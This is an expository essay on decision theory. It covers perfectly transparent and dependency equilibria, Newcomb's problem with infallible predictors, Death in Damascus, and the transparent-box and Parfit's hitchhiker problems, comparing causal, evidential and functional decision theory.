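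Pareto-optimality doesn't mean that everyone does better than under backward induction. Suppose we change the game of trust so that Mary gets 3 if Peter ends it at once. By backward induction he still ends it, so she gets 3. Under perfect prediction, he trusts her and she gets only 1. If Mary could convince Peter in advance that she would cheat, he would end the game and she would get 3. But the method rules out cheating because, if Peter foresaw it, she would never get the chance to cheat. So if players could choose what others foresaw them doing, they wouldn't always choose the equilibrium.

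### Players who choose at the same time

Fourny extended the idea to simultaneous choices, again without ties or random acts. We first find the highest payoff each player can guarantee, whatever the other does, and discard every outcome that gives either player less than that. We then repeat this with the remaining outcomes until no more can be discarded. Any outcome left is a "perfectly transparent equilibrium".

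In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so we discard the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. Cooperating then guarantees 2, so we also discard mutual defection, which leaves only mutual cooperation.

In Chicken, each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so we discard the crash. Going straight then guarantees either driver 3, but no outcome gives both drivers 3, so we discard all the remaining outcomes and there is no equilibrium. The physicist and writer Douglas Hofstadter had earlier suggested that players in a symmetric game should expect to reach the same answer and choose the action that is best if both take it, which in Chicken is to swerve. Fourny rejects that outcome because each driver, knowing that a crash is impossible, would prefer to go straight.

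Fourny proves that a simultaneous game has at most one such equilibrium, and that it is Pareto-optimal if it exists. In a computer search of 12 million games with three acts per player, about 9 million had one. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* combines the two concepts into one that also covers games in which players see only some of the earlier moves.

Matching Pennies has ties, which Fourny suggests removing with small changes to the payoffs, but these changes can determine who wins. Suppose Anna and Ben would each slightly rather lose with heads than with tails. The first round removes each player's worst outcome, and Anna shows tails in both. She has to show heads, so Ben shows tails and wins. If Anna would instead slightly rather lose with tails, the first round leaves only outcomes in which Ben shows heads, and Anna wins.

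When Ben wins, Anna correctly foresees his tails and still shows heads. She no longer copies what she expects, because she believes that if she had shown tails, he would have foreseen it. This removes the contradiction by changing how Anna responds to her predictions, so it doesn't show that the original Anna and Ben could predict each other.

### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar idea with probabilities. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, reports having put it aside 24 years earlier because it seemed of doubtful sense. We start with a probability for each combination of acts, which may make one player's act evidence about the other's. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is Anna's payoff, the value of act *a* to her is

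*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum covers all of Ben's acts *b*. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act that Anna might choose has the highest value open to her, and the same is true of Ben. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, *P*(*b*) replaces *P*(*b* | *a*), so her own act tells her nothing about his.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium. If both players are certain to cooperate, *P*(*b* | *a*) is undefined when *a* is defection, so Spohn uses a limit. Suppose both cooperate 99 percent of the time and both defect the other 1 percent. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, and cooperating stays better as the 1 percent shrinks to zero.

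This concept allows far more outcomes than Fourny's. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium on Spohn's definition, although *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that this fails under a slightly stricter definition of the limiting cases. Both drivers swerving in Chicken is a dependency equilibrium too. In Matching Pennies, the equilibria range from Anna always winning to Ben always winning. In the equilibrium where Anna always wins, both show heads half the time and both show tails the other half, so each can predict the other's coin exactly from their own. Ben sees no reason to change, because he believes Anna's coin will match his whichever side he shows.

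*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places the two concepts at opposite ends of a scale, with independent players at the Nash end. Between the two ends, the designer of a set-up can draw a graph showing which players may depend on one another.

### How a choice could be linked to an earlier forecast

The main objection to all these concepts is that a player's choice can't affect what others have already foreseen. When Mary's turn comes, Peter has already trusted her, so she can cheat and get 2. Similarly, whatever Ben has decided in the prisoner's dilemma, Anna gets 1 more by defecting.

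Fourny and Dupuy reply that the objection confuses two kinds of dependence. Mary doesn't cause Peter's forecast, but it may still be true that if she had chosen differently, he would have forecast differently. They compare this with two entangled photons, whose measurements are correlated although neither causes the other. The comparison shows that such correlations exist, but it supports their view only weakly, because Mary chooses what to do, while an experimenter can't choose the result of a measurement. Nothing the experimenter does choose at one photon makes a detectable difference at the other.

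Fourny presents the view as a third decision theory, distinct from the causal and evidential theories. He suggests that a player may be unable to tell whether they are making the real choice or are part of the predictor's simulation. That would give an ordinary causal link between choice and forecast, since what the simulated player does affects the forecast. But this explanation works only if the predictor simulates people closely enough to leave them in doubt.

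Another reply is that the players don't need to be perfect predictors. According to *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), they reach the same outcome as long as they all believe that they are. If Peter believes it and Mary doesn't, she cheats and he loses 1.

Spohn replies that two acts can be correlated because they have a common cause. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, consider the charge that their players engage in "magical thinking", the belief that one's own act influences the other player's. Their example is two criminals who worked together for years and formed linked expectations before the police separated them. They argue that a player's choice comes from beliefs and desires that the other player may have influenced long before. This is their answer to critics who might say that a player has to treat a choice as an intervention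 with no earlier causes. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, develops this into a model in which agents include their own decision-making among the causes of what they do.

This explains how the correlation could arise without backward causation. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because Spohn accepts that the players are free to break the link and that a player who does so defects. If Anna can do that without changing Ben's act, she gains. The reply is strongest for agents that can't break the link, such as two copies of one deterministic program that receive the same input.

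FairBot needs no unusual link of this kind. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a program to play for them, and Ben chooses FairBot. If Anna also chooses FairBot, she gets 2. If she chooses a program that defects against FairBot, Ben's program finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so she gets 1. Her choice affects what Ben's program does because his program reads hers. Two FairBots therefore form an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. Two programs that always defect form another, so Anna and Ben still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

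## Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor

The fixed-point test confirms that Newcomb's problem is coherent with an infallible predictor. Let *c* be the player's choice and *f* the forecast, with 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. An infallible predictor makes *f* = *c*, and because the forecast is sealed, the player's rule is a constant, either *c* = 1 or *c* = 0. Each constant has exactly one solution:

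| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| Player takes both boxes | Impossible | $1,000 |

The set-up stays coherent even if the player can toss a coin. Commenting on readers' letters in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick repeats the original essay's rule that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the player will leave the choice to chance. The predictor then has to foresee only that the player will toss a coin, not how it will land.

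The set-up is contradictory if the player can also predict the predictor and intends to defy it. The player's rule is then *c* = 1 − *f*, which has no solution together with *f* = *c*. This is the pair in which one agent, here the predictor, copies and the other opposes. The contradiction requires both the player's knowledge of the prediction and its intention to defy it. The player who simulated its predictor only to win more money had a constant rule, so that case was consistent.

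A defiant player who can't learn the forecast also has a constant rule. Isaac Asimov wrote to the magazine that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture against an all-knowing God, although he expected the second box to be empty. That makes him very easy to predict. To prove the predictor wrong, he would have to take one box whenever the forecast was two-boxing, but he couldn't know the forecast.

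### Comparisons with impossible outcomes

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more than taking one, whether the $1,000,000 box is full or empty. But if the predictor is infallible, one outcome in each comparison is impossible, because nobody can win $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or leave with nothing by taking one. One-boxers therefore object that the player is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

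Causal theorists answer that every decision involves outcomes that won't happen, because the player will perform only one of the acts. They judge the other act by what it would have led to. The money was in the box before the player chose, and taking the second box wouldn't have removed it. Kment states a rule of this kind in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*: we should judge an act by how likely a good outcome is in worlds where we perform it and everything our decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. The contents of the box are therefore the same in those worlds, because the decision doesn't affect them.

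Whether this defence works depends on what "infallible" means. It may mean that the predictor is never wrong in the actual world, or that it can't be wrong in any possible world. In the first sense, there are possible worlds where the predictor makes a mistake, although those worlds don't fit the description of the case. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, describes a dispute about these worlds between David Lewis and Terence Horgan. They disagree about what would have happened if a one-boxer had taken both boxes. Lewis keeps the past as it was, so the player would have won $1,001,000. Horgan keeps the predictor's accuracy, so the opaque box would have been empty.

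Horgan argues that because the player is virtually certain that the predictor is right, worlds where it errs are irrelevant to the decision. But certainty about what will happen doesn't settle what would have happened otherwise. A passenger may be certain that her train will arrive on time and still know that it would be late if she pulled the emergency cord. The train example doesn't fully answer Horgan, because the player expects the predictor to be right about either act, whereas the passenger doesn't expect the train to be on time if she pulls the cord. The two sides agree on what the player should expect after each act, but disagree about whether she should choose by comparing those expectations.

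The one-boxer's objection is much stronger if the predictor can't be wrong in any possible world. No possible world then contains both two-boxing and a full opaque box, so the player can't win $1,001,000. Craig takes an argument for this case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, with God as the predictor. If you took both boxes, God would have believed that you would, and if you took both and God believed it, the opaque box would be empty. So if you took both, the opaque box would be empty. A causal theorist can still deny that the choice *causes* the box to be empty, but can't defend two-boxing by appealing to what the player would have won.

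The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected that one-boxing makes sense here only if the choice affects the past. Craig replies that the choice makes a statement about the future true, which isn't a causal relation, and that God knows all true statements. This explains why God's belief is true, but not how the player's choice on Friday led someone to put money in a box on Thursday. Placing money in a box is an ordinary event that needs a cause.

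Nozick tried to strengthen the case for two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, the friend hopes that you will take both boxes. But if the predictor is infallible and the friend sees a million dollars, the friend can deduce that you will take only one box, and so is hoping for something that won't happen.

### Nozick's two verdicts

Philosophers often attribute to Nozick the view that one should take both boxes if the predictor is almost certain to be right, but only one if it is perfect. Nozick's defence of two-boxing relies on a comparison with a man who doesn't know whether S or T was his father. S carried a gene that causes a fatal disease in middle age and also inclines people towards scholarship. The man is choosing between academia and baseball, and slightly prefers academia.

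Craig assigns values to the outcomes. With the gene, an academic career is worth −20 and baseball −25. Without it, they are worth 100 and 95. Suppose the man is 90 percent likely to have the gene if he becomes an academic and 10 percent likely if he plays baseball. The expected value is then −8 for the academic career and 83 for baseball. Nozick calls choosing baseball for this reason "perfectly wild", because the choice can't change who the man's father was.

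The example is less clear than it looks. Nozick conceded that the man's preference for the academic life should already be evidence that he has the gene, so he may learn nothing new from the choice itself. Nozick also warned that we can't settle a hard case just by finding a similar easy one, since whatever makes the easy case easier might also justify a different decision.

In the passage Craig quotes, Nozick says that "there is no problem" if the predictor looks into the future and sees what the player does, and that the player then takes only the second box. This verdict depends on how the predictor works. A psychologist who examined the player's brain on Thursday might also never be wrong, but would not see the choice made on Friday. If this difference matters, it is because the choice helps to produce the first predictor's forecast but not the psychologist's.

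### How accurate the predictor has to be

Evidential decision theory weights each prize by its probability given the act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever act the player chooses. Then

value of one box = 1,000,000*p*

value of both boxes = 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*.

The two are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, so *p* = 0.5005. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing at any higher accuracy.

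| Predictor's accuracy | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Someone who needs $1,000 tonight and has no use for more should take both boxes. The cutoff for the predictor's accuracy also depends on the prizes. If the opaque box held $1,200 instead of $1 million, the cutoff would rise to about 92 percent.

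Evidential decision theory recommends one box in every row of the table below the first, and causal decision theory recommends both boxes in every row. Neither recommendation changes in the last row, where the predictor is perfect, so many people think perfection doesn't matter. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. In the forum thread *Is Omega Impossible?*, a poster suspected that assuming an infallible predictor was like assuming 2 + 2 = 5. Commenters replied that the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance, and that the perfect case is the limit of the imperfect ones.

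One argument for one-boxing, that two-boxers rely on impossible outcomes, requires a perfect predictor. If the predictor makes one mistake in a million, all four outcomes in the payoff table are possible. A one-boxer with no other argument would have to switch to two-boxing after the predictor's first error. The expected winnings give a better reason to one-box, because they hardly change when the error rate rises from zero to one in a million.

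The figure of 50.05 percent is easy to misuse because a predictor can have high overall accuracy even when the forecasts have no connection to individual players' choices. If 90 percent of players take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 90 percent of the time, but every opaque box is empty and one-boxers get nothing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the accuracy among one-boxers plus the accuracy among two-boxers exceeds 1.001, and for this predictor the sum is exactly 1.

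Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the forecast. In his version, quoted in *Prisoners Dilemma*, each prisoner can take a visible $1,000, and a prisoner who declines it earns the other a million. Lewis thought that two prisoners need only be mildly similar for their choices to match more than the required 50.05 percent of the time. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, replies that the prisoners' choices have to be correlated, which similarity alone doesn't guarantee. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms are as similar as possible and still match only half the time.

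How a predictor achieves its accuracy also matters. One commenter in the thread imagined a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. It would beat chance because some people are honest, but the best plan would be to promise to take one box and then take both. An infallible predictor can't work this way, because that lie would make its prediction wrong.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

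Of the first 148 letters from readers trying to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor can't exist because it leads to a contradiction. Some of these readers thought that the problem assumes a genuine choice, and that a predictable choice isn't genuine. Nozick thought this view was hard to establish, since what the predictor foresees appears to be a choice.

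In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) make a more exact version of the charge. They argue that the problem conflates two games that differ in what each side controls. Benford, a physicist, had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him.

In the game that a player they call Fearful has in mind, the predictor fixes how the forecast depends on the choice, and the player fixes the probability of each choice:

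*P*(*c*, *f*) = *P*(*f* | *c*) *P*(*c*).

If the predictor is accurate, the best strategy is to take one box. In the game imagined by another player, Realist, the two sides act independently:

*P*(*c*, *f*) = *P*(*c*) *P*(*f*).

Taking both boxes is then best, whatever the probability of each forecast.

Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose Realist takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast. Then the forecast can't match the choice every time, so Realist limits the predictor's accuracy, which the predictor is supposed to control in Fearful's game. If the forecast does always match the choice, the player's probabilities determine the forecast's probabilities, and the predictor can't set them independently. A similar conflict arises at almost any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction "a red herring". The argument also holds if the forecast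 comes after the choice.

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), a later version of the paper, calls a game "over-played" if the players have strategies that can't all occur together. Such a game contradicts the assumption that the players choose independently. Wolpert's theorem about two independent predictors rests on the same kind of conflict.

They are right that the two games are incompatible, but most defenders of two-boxing aren't playing Realist's game. In that game, the choice is no evidence about what the box contains, but Nozick points out that people who accept the argument for two-boxing expect to leave with only $1,000. These two-boxers accept Fearful's probabilities but deny that a rational player should use them to compare the acts. If the predictor is infallible, *f* = *c* by definition, which rules out Realist's game for any player whose choice is uncertain. Evidential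 and causal theorists can agree on all this and still disagree about whether to take both boxes.

### Slezak's defiant player and Jeffrey's staircase

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, defends a "no-box" view, on which neither choice is right because the problem is paradoxical. The predictor, on this account, is a mirror in which players unknowingly compete against themselves. Slezak represents the hidden self-reference like this:

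1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

This is a contradiction with the same form as the liar paradox. But the first line describes the defiant player who knows the forecast and follows the rule *c* = 1 − *f*, so it isn't part of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers may hope that the predictor has wrongly forecast one-boxing, but they take both boxes whatever it forecast.

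Slezak also suggests a way to build the set-up. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. A computer could use this signal to fill the box or leave it empty before the player consciously chooses. Slezak says this would present the player with exactly the same choice problem. If so, the problem can't be contradictory, because nobody can build something that satisfies a contradictory description.

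Maitzen and Wilson blamed the puzzle on a hidden regress. According to Slezak, they thought it involves an infinitely long statement that nobody can understand. Slezak rejects this because a paradox needs a statement we do understand. The fixed-point test gives another reason to reject it, because *f* = *c* fully describes how the forecast depends on the choice and is very short.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to a view similar to Slezak's late in life. In 1983 he called Newcomb's problem a science-fiction successor to the problems of predestination. By 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem, and compared it to Escher's drawing of a staircase where "an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started".

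The comparison with Escher's staircase fits the reasoning of a player who decides on one box, sees that both would pay more, switches, realises that the predictor will have foreseen the switch, and returns to one box. It doesn't fit the set-up itself, because Newcomb's problem has two complete and consistent outcomes, while the staircase is impossible as a whole even though every part of it looks possible.

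Jeffrey could accept this and still deny that there is anything to decide, since only one outcome is possible once an infallible predictor has made its forecast. But the player doesn't know which one, and still has to do something. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* argues that a person faces Newcomb's problem as long as they believe someone has predicted their choice. Even if the predictor were a fraud, a player who believed in it would need a reason to take one box or two.

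### Gaifman on reasons that refer to the choice

Gaifman is also concerned with self-reference but doesn't conclude that Newcomb's problem is defective. He starts from a different puzzle, in which Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total, and a trustworthy Mr. Z promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking $10 looks irrational, but if it earned the bonus it would be rational, so it doesn't earn the bonus. Taking $20 in the hope of the bonus fails for the same reason.

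In a second example, Eve is inclined to lend money to a friend. She follows the advice of anyone whose predictions have been right at least 80 percent of the time. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, warns her that the friend won't repay the loan, and adds that Eve will lend the money anyway. Either choice then breaks Eve's rule. If she lends the money, Cassandra has been right eight times out of nine, or 89 percent, so Eve should have taken her advice. If she refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78 percent, so Eve should have ignored the warning and lent the money.

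Gaifman's remedy is an "acyclicity principle". A person's reasons for an act may refer to the available acts but not to the person's choice among them, unless the choice is meant to show something to someone else. Adam must therefore ignore the bonus and take $20. Eve must leave Cassandra's second prediction out of her reasoning, and she refuses the loan.

The principle's implications for Newcomb's problem are less clear. If the player's choice has no bearing on the contents of the box, the principle forbids treating the choice as evidence about them, and the player should take both boxes. Otherwise, the player may use that evidence and take one. Gaifman thinks the choice does have a bearing. He thinks the perfect predictor only confuses matters, and imagines instead that Eve has watched many rounds in which one-boxers got rich. He argues that since anyone can take one box, Eve can't treat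 her choice as having no bearing on the contents, even though they are already settled.

This makes the principle compatible with either answer, and Gaifman's argument for one-boxing comes from the repeated trials. He compares Lewis, who said it wasn't his fault that the predictor rewards irrational people, to a gambler who sees 90 tails in 100 tosses and still bets on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. The comparison is unfair to Lewis because the gambler ignores evidence about how the coin will land, while a two-boxer fully expects the opaque box to be empty.

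*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024) offers two-boxers a different defence, which is that missing out on the million can make a person look absurd without making them irrational. A two-boxer can then admit that something is wrong with ending up poor in this way. But anyone who thinks rational choice is about doing well will ask why the absurdity doesn't count against the choice.

### Death in Damascus

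Slezak retells a story by Somerset Maugham in which a servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad and flees to Samarra. Death is surprised to have seen him in Baghdad, because they have an appointment that night in Samarra. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a version set in Damascus and Aleppo. Death has forecast which city a man will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there. The man knows this, but he doesn't know which city Death has forecast. He wants to be in the other one.

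If Death's forecasts are infallible, the set-up has two consistent outcomes. The man and Death are both in Damascus, or both in Aleppo, and he dies either way. His wish to avoid Death creates no contradiction, because he can't act on a forecast he doesn't know. If he could learn the forecast and always went to the other city, no outcome would be consistent.

Causal decision theory nevertheless gives him no stable recommendation, because it favours whichever city he has not settled on. Suppose the man is 90 percent confident that he will go to Aleppo. He should then be 90 percent confident that Death is there. Death's location is already fixed, so under causal decision theory he has a 90 percent chance of surviving in Damascus and a 10 percent chance in Aleppo. He decides on Damascus. But now he has reason to think that Death foresaw this, so Aleppo looks safer.

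Newcomb's problem doesn't cause this instability, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more however confident the player is that the box is full. The instability can arise even with an imperfect predictor. If Death were right only 60 percent of the time, a man 90 percent confident of going to Aleppo would think there was a 58 percent chance that Death would be in Aleppo, and he would still prefer Damascus.

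The man stops favoring one city over the other only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either. Each then seems to offer a 50 percent chance of survival, and some causal theorists accept that his deliberation ends there. But he still has to choose a city, and once he knows which one, he will wish he had chosen the other. Evidential decision theory avoids this problem because it treats both cities as certain death, so it gives him no reason to prefer either.

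If Gaifman is right that people can't use forecasts of their own choices as reasons, the man can't start his reasoning, because it depends on how confident he is about where he will go. This removes the instability but leaves him with no way to estimate where Death is, so he can't use causal decision theory to choose where to go.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used a case like this against causal decision theory. Suppose the man can pay a dollar to let a coin choose the city, and Death can't foresee how the coin will land. Tossing it gives him a 50 percent chance of survival, while choosing for himself means certain death. Yet causal decision theory implies that he should keep his dollar, because however confident he is about where he will go, the theory always assigns at least one city a 50 percent or better chance of survival without the coin.

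## Decision problems in which the agent sees the prediction

Newcomb's problem is consistent with an infallible predictor because the opaque box hides the forecast. If both boxes are transparent, the player can see whether the million is there before choosing, and so knows what the predictor forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher. The player can now react to the forecast, as Ismael's red and green box does, so "takes one box" is no longer enough to describe the player. We need a policy, a plan that gives an act for everything the player might see.

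The player has four possible policies. On seeing the million, the player can take only the large box or both boxes, and the choice is the same on seeing that the large box is empty.

### Four policies and two rules for filling the box

Authors often have the predictor fill the large box if and only if the player will in fact take that box alone. Let *f* be 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Let π(*f*) be 1 if the player's policy is to take one box on seeing *f*, and 0 if it is to take both. A predictor that never breaks this "actual-choice rule" makes

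*f* = π(*f*).

If the player always takes one box, the equation holds only when the box is full, and if the player always takes both, it holds only when the box is empty. If the player takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, the equation becomes *f* = *f*, which holds in either case. If the player does the reverse, it becomes *f* = 1 − *f*, which holds in neither.

We can remove the problem by changing the rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if the player *would* take one box on seeing it full. This "conditional rule" gives

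*f* = π(1).

The right-hand side no longer depends on *f*, so every policy has exactly one solution.

| Policy | Actual-choice rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Full: $1,000,000 | Full: $1,000,000 |
| Take one box only if it is full | Full: $1,000,000, or empty: $1,000 | Full: $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Empty: $1,000 | Empty: $1,000 |
| Take one box only if it is empty | No consistent outcome | Empty: $0 |

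In the last row, the player would take both boxes if they saw the million, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. The player then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

The transparent problem is therefore well defined with an infallible predictor as long as the prediction is conditional and the condition is specified. If the predictor filled the box whenever the player would take one box on seeing it *empty*, the policy in the last row would go from worst to best, because that player would find the million, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

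Conditional predictions are harder to check than ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 people play under the conditional rule, and all 600 who see a full box take only that box. The predictor's record is perfect, but its forecasts about the other 400 were never tested. Some of them may insist that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full, and the record alone can't prove them wrong.

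A player can also use the boxes to find out what the predictor knows. Arbital's wiki article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that the large box reflects the predictor's knowledge of anything that could affect the choice, and that this knowledge could easily be worth more than a million dollars. Suppose the player has until evening to choose, and resolves to take one box only if the stock market rises that day. If the box is full, the market will rise, so the player can bet heavily on a rise and then take one box as planned. An empty box is less informative. It shows that the market would not have risen if the player had seen a full box, which forecasts the actual day only if the player's bets don't move the market.

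### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case with much the same structure. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. She is very good at telling whether he will, but she can't make him pay after the ride. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the payment is $1,000 and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Being rescued corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying a rescuer, affects people's intuitions.

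If the driver is perfect, a hitchhiker who never pays will never reach town. She might have predicted that he won't pay, but that is true of everyone she leaves behind, including people who would have paid. A driver who gives lifts only to those who will in fact pay could leave a willing payer to die and still be right, because he never pays her. Or she might have predicted that he wouldn't pay *if he were in town*. This distinguishes him from a willing payer, but it seems to be about a situation that can't occur.

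*Perfect Predictor*, another wiki article, uses the term "conditionally consistent" for situations like this, which are possible for people who would make one decision and impossible for people who would make another. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong explains that they cause trouble because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything. "A perfect driver has brought to town a man who never pays" is a contradiction, so it implies that he pays, that he doesn't pay, and everything else.

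One remedy is to allow a small chance of error. Leong imagines a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If she draws 1, she takes the hitchhiker whatever he would do, and otherwise she predicts him perfectly. A man who never pays then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching town. Even if she draws another number, we can easily imagine that she had drawn 1 and ask what he would have done.

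The remedy hardly changes the stakes. In Leong's version, a hitchhiker who pays loses 50, and dying counts as a loss of 1,000,000. A hitchhiker who never pays therefore loses 999,900 on average, while one who always pays still loses 50. A hitchhiker also couldn't easily tell the two drivers apart by their records.

A hitchhiker may reasonably treat a perfect predictor and a fallible one differently. He might pay a driver who can't be wrong, but keep his money if the driver might have picked him up by chance. A forecast of how he would treat the fallible driver would then be wrong for the perfect one.

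### Predicting the response to an impossible description

Leong proposes instead that the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an input that describes being in town. The proposal splits the hitchhiker's thinking into two stages:

1. He turns what he observes, such as "first the desert, then the town", into a label for a situation, without checking that the situation is possible.
2. His decision rule turns the label into an act.

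A man who never pays follows a rule that gives the output "don't pay" for the input "in town". The driver can predict this output even though the man is not in town in any consistent world. Leong holds that we can meaningfully ask what someone would do on receiving a description of an impossible situation, but not what they would do in the situation itself.

This is what the conditional rule for the boxes requires, since π(1) has a value even if the box is empty. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, already works this way. It recommends the policy that would have seemed best before the agent observed anything, and its policies include acts for observations that the agent could never consistently make.

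Several people objected in the discussion of the post, and one of the disagreements was mostly about words. A commenter thought "meaningless" was misleading, because if we can work out the response to the description, we have found a way to reason about the impossible situation. Leong replied that all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so an agent who reasoned about them directly would have to respond to them all in the same way, whereas their descriptions can differ.

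The same commenter's more important point was that an agent that seems to be in a situation can't safely conclude that the situation is possible, because a predictor may only be considering it. Suppose the hitchhiker thinks, "I'm in town, so the driver has already rescued me and I can keep my money." If the driver predicts that the hitchhiker would think this, the hitchhiker never gets to town.

Another commenter thought there was no need for impossible situations, because no possible world contains both a driver who predicts perfectly and a rescued man who doesn't pay. On this view, the hitchhiker just finds out which kind of person he is. Leong answered that this leaves the original question open, because it doesn't explain what the driver predicted about the man she left behind. Someone else pointed out that in some logics a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Leong replied that only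 some agents can reason in such logics, whereas every agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes.

In a discussion of the transparent boxes, a commenter wrote a short program in which the predictor shows a simulated player a full box, sees that the player would take both boxes, and leaves the real box empty. The program ran without contradiction. Someone replied that in the usual statement of the problem, you see the full box yourself, whereas in the program only the simulated player sees it. Read literally, a perfect predictor and a full box imply that you will take one box, which leaves nothing to decide. Both sides eventually agreed that the program captured the sensible reading of the problem, and that this reading is an interpretation.

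Leong's proposal works well for programs, because we can give a program any input we like. It is less clear that it works for people. To predict what the hitchhiker would do in town, the driver would have to know how the hitchhiker would react to a convincing illusion of being there, and a hitchhiker who suspected a test might pay only for that reason.

### What the three decision theories advise

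Causal decision theory recommends that a player who sees the million take both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 behind can't have put the million there. Evidential decision theory favours one box when the money is hidden, but it also recommends both boxes once the player sees the million, because taking one box then gives no further evidence that the million is there. Both theories also advise the rescued hitchhiker not to pay. A hitchhiker who follows either theory and foresees this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

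Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and paying the driver, because the forecast depends on what the agent's decision procedure outputs for this input. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about what each player would do on seeing a full box. A player who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty expects $990,010. A player who always takes both expects $11,000, the same as in the ordinary problem.

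Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments. Causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before the prediction, and a theory that doesn't require this seems better. An evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, although more information shouldn't make a rational agent expect to do worse.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* gives a concrete example of this binding. Before seeing the boxes, the player can deposit $1,001, which they get back only if they take one box. If the large box is full, taking both boxes then yields $999,999 after the lost deposit, a dollar less than taking only the large one. But the author could not get evidential decision theory to choose the deposit when the predictor was perfect, though friends had expected it to.

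*When to take one box, when to take two* argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. The player might then be the simulation, as in Fourny's suggestion, and so have a causal effect on the forecast, which is why causal decision theory recommends taking one box. The paper makes this argument about the ordinary Newcomb problem, but we can extend it to transparent boxes. If the simulated player takes one box, the real player gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth it if the chance of being the simulation is above one in a thousand, assuming the simulation cares about the real player's winnings.

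The case for choosing whole policies doesn't depend on perfect prediction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about her, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half, and she loses only 25 cents. Her loss with a high card depends on what she would have done with a low one.

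### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Defenders of functional decision theory have a general account of why agents that follow it do well. It appears in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the theory originated. The piece is an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, who suspected that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, so that it doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them.

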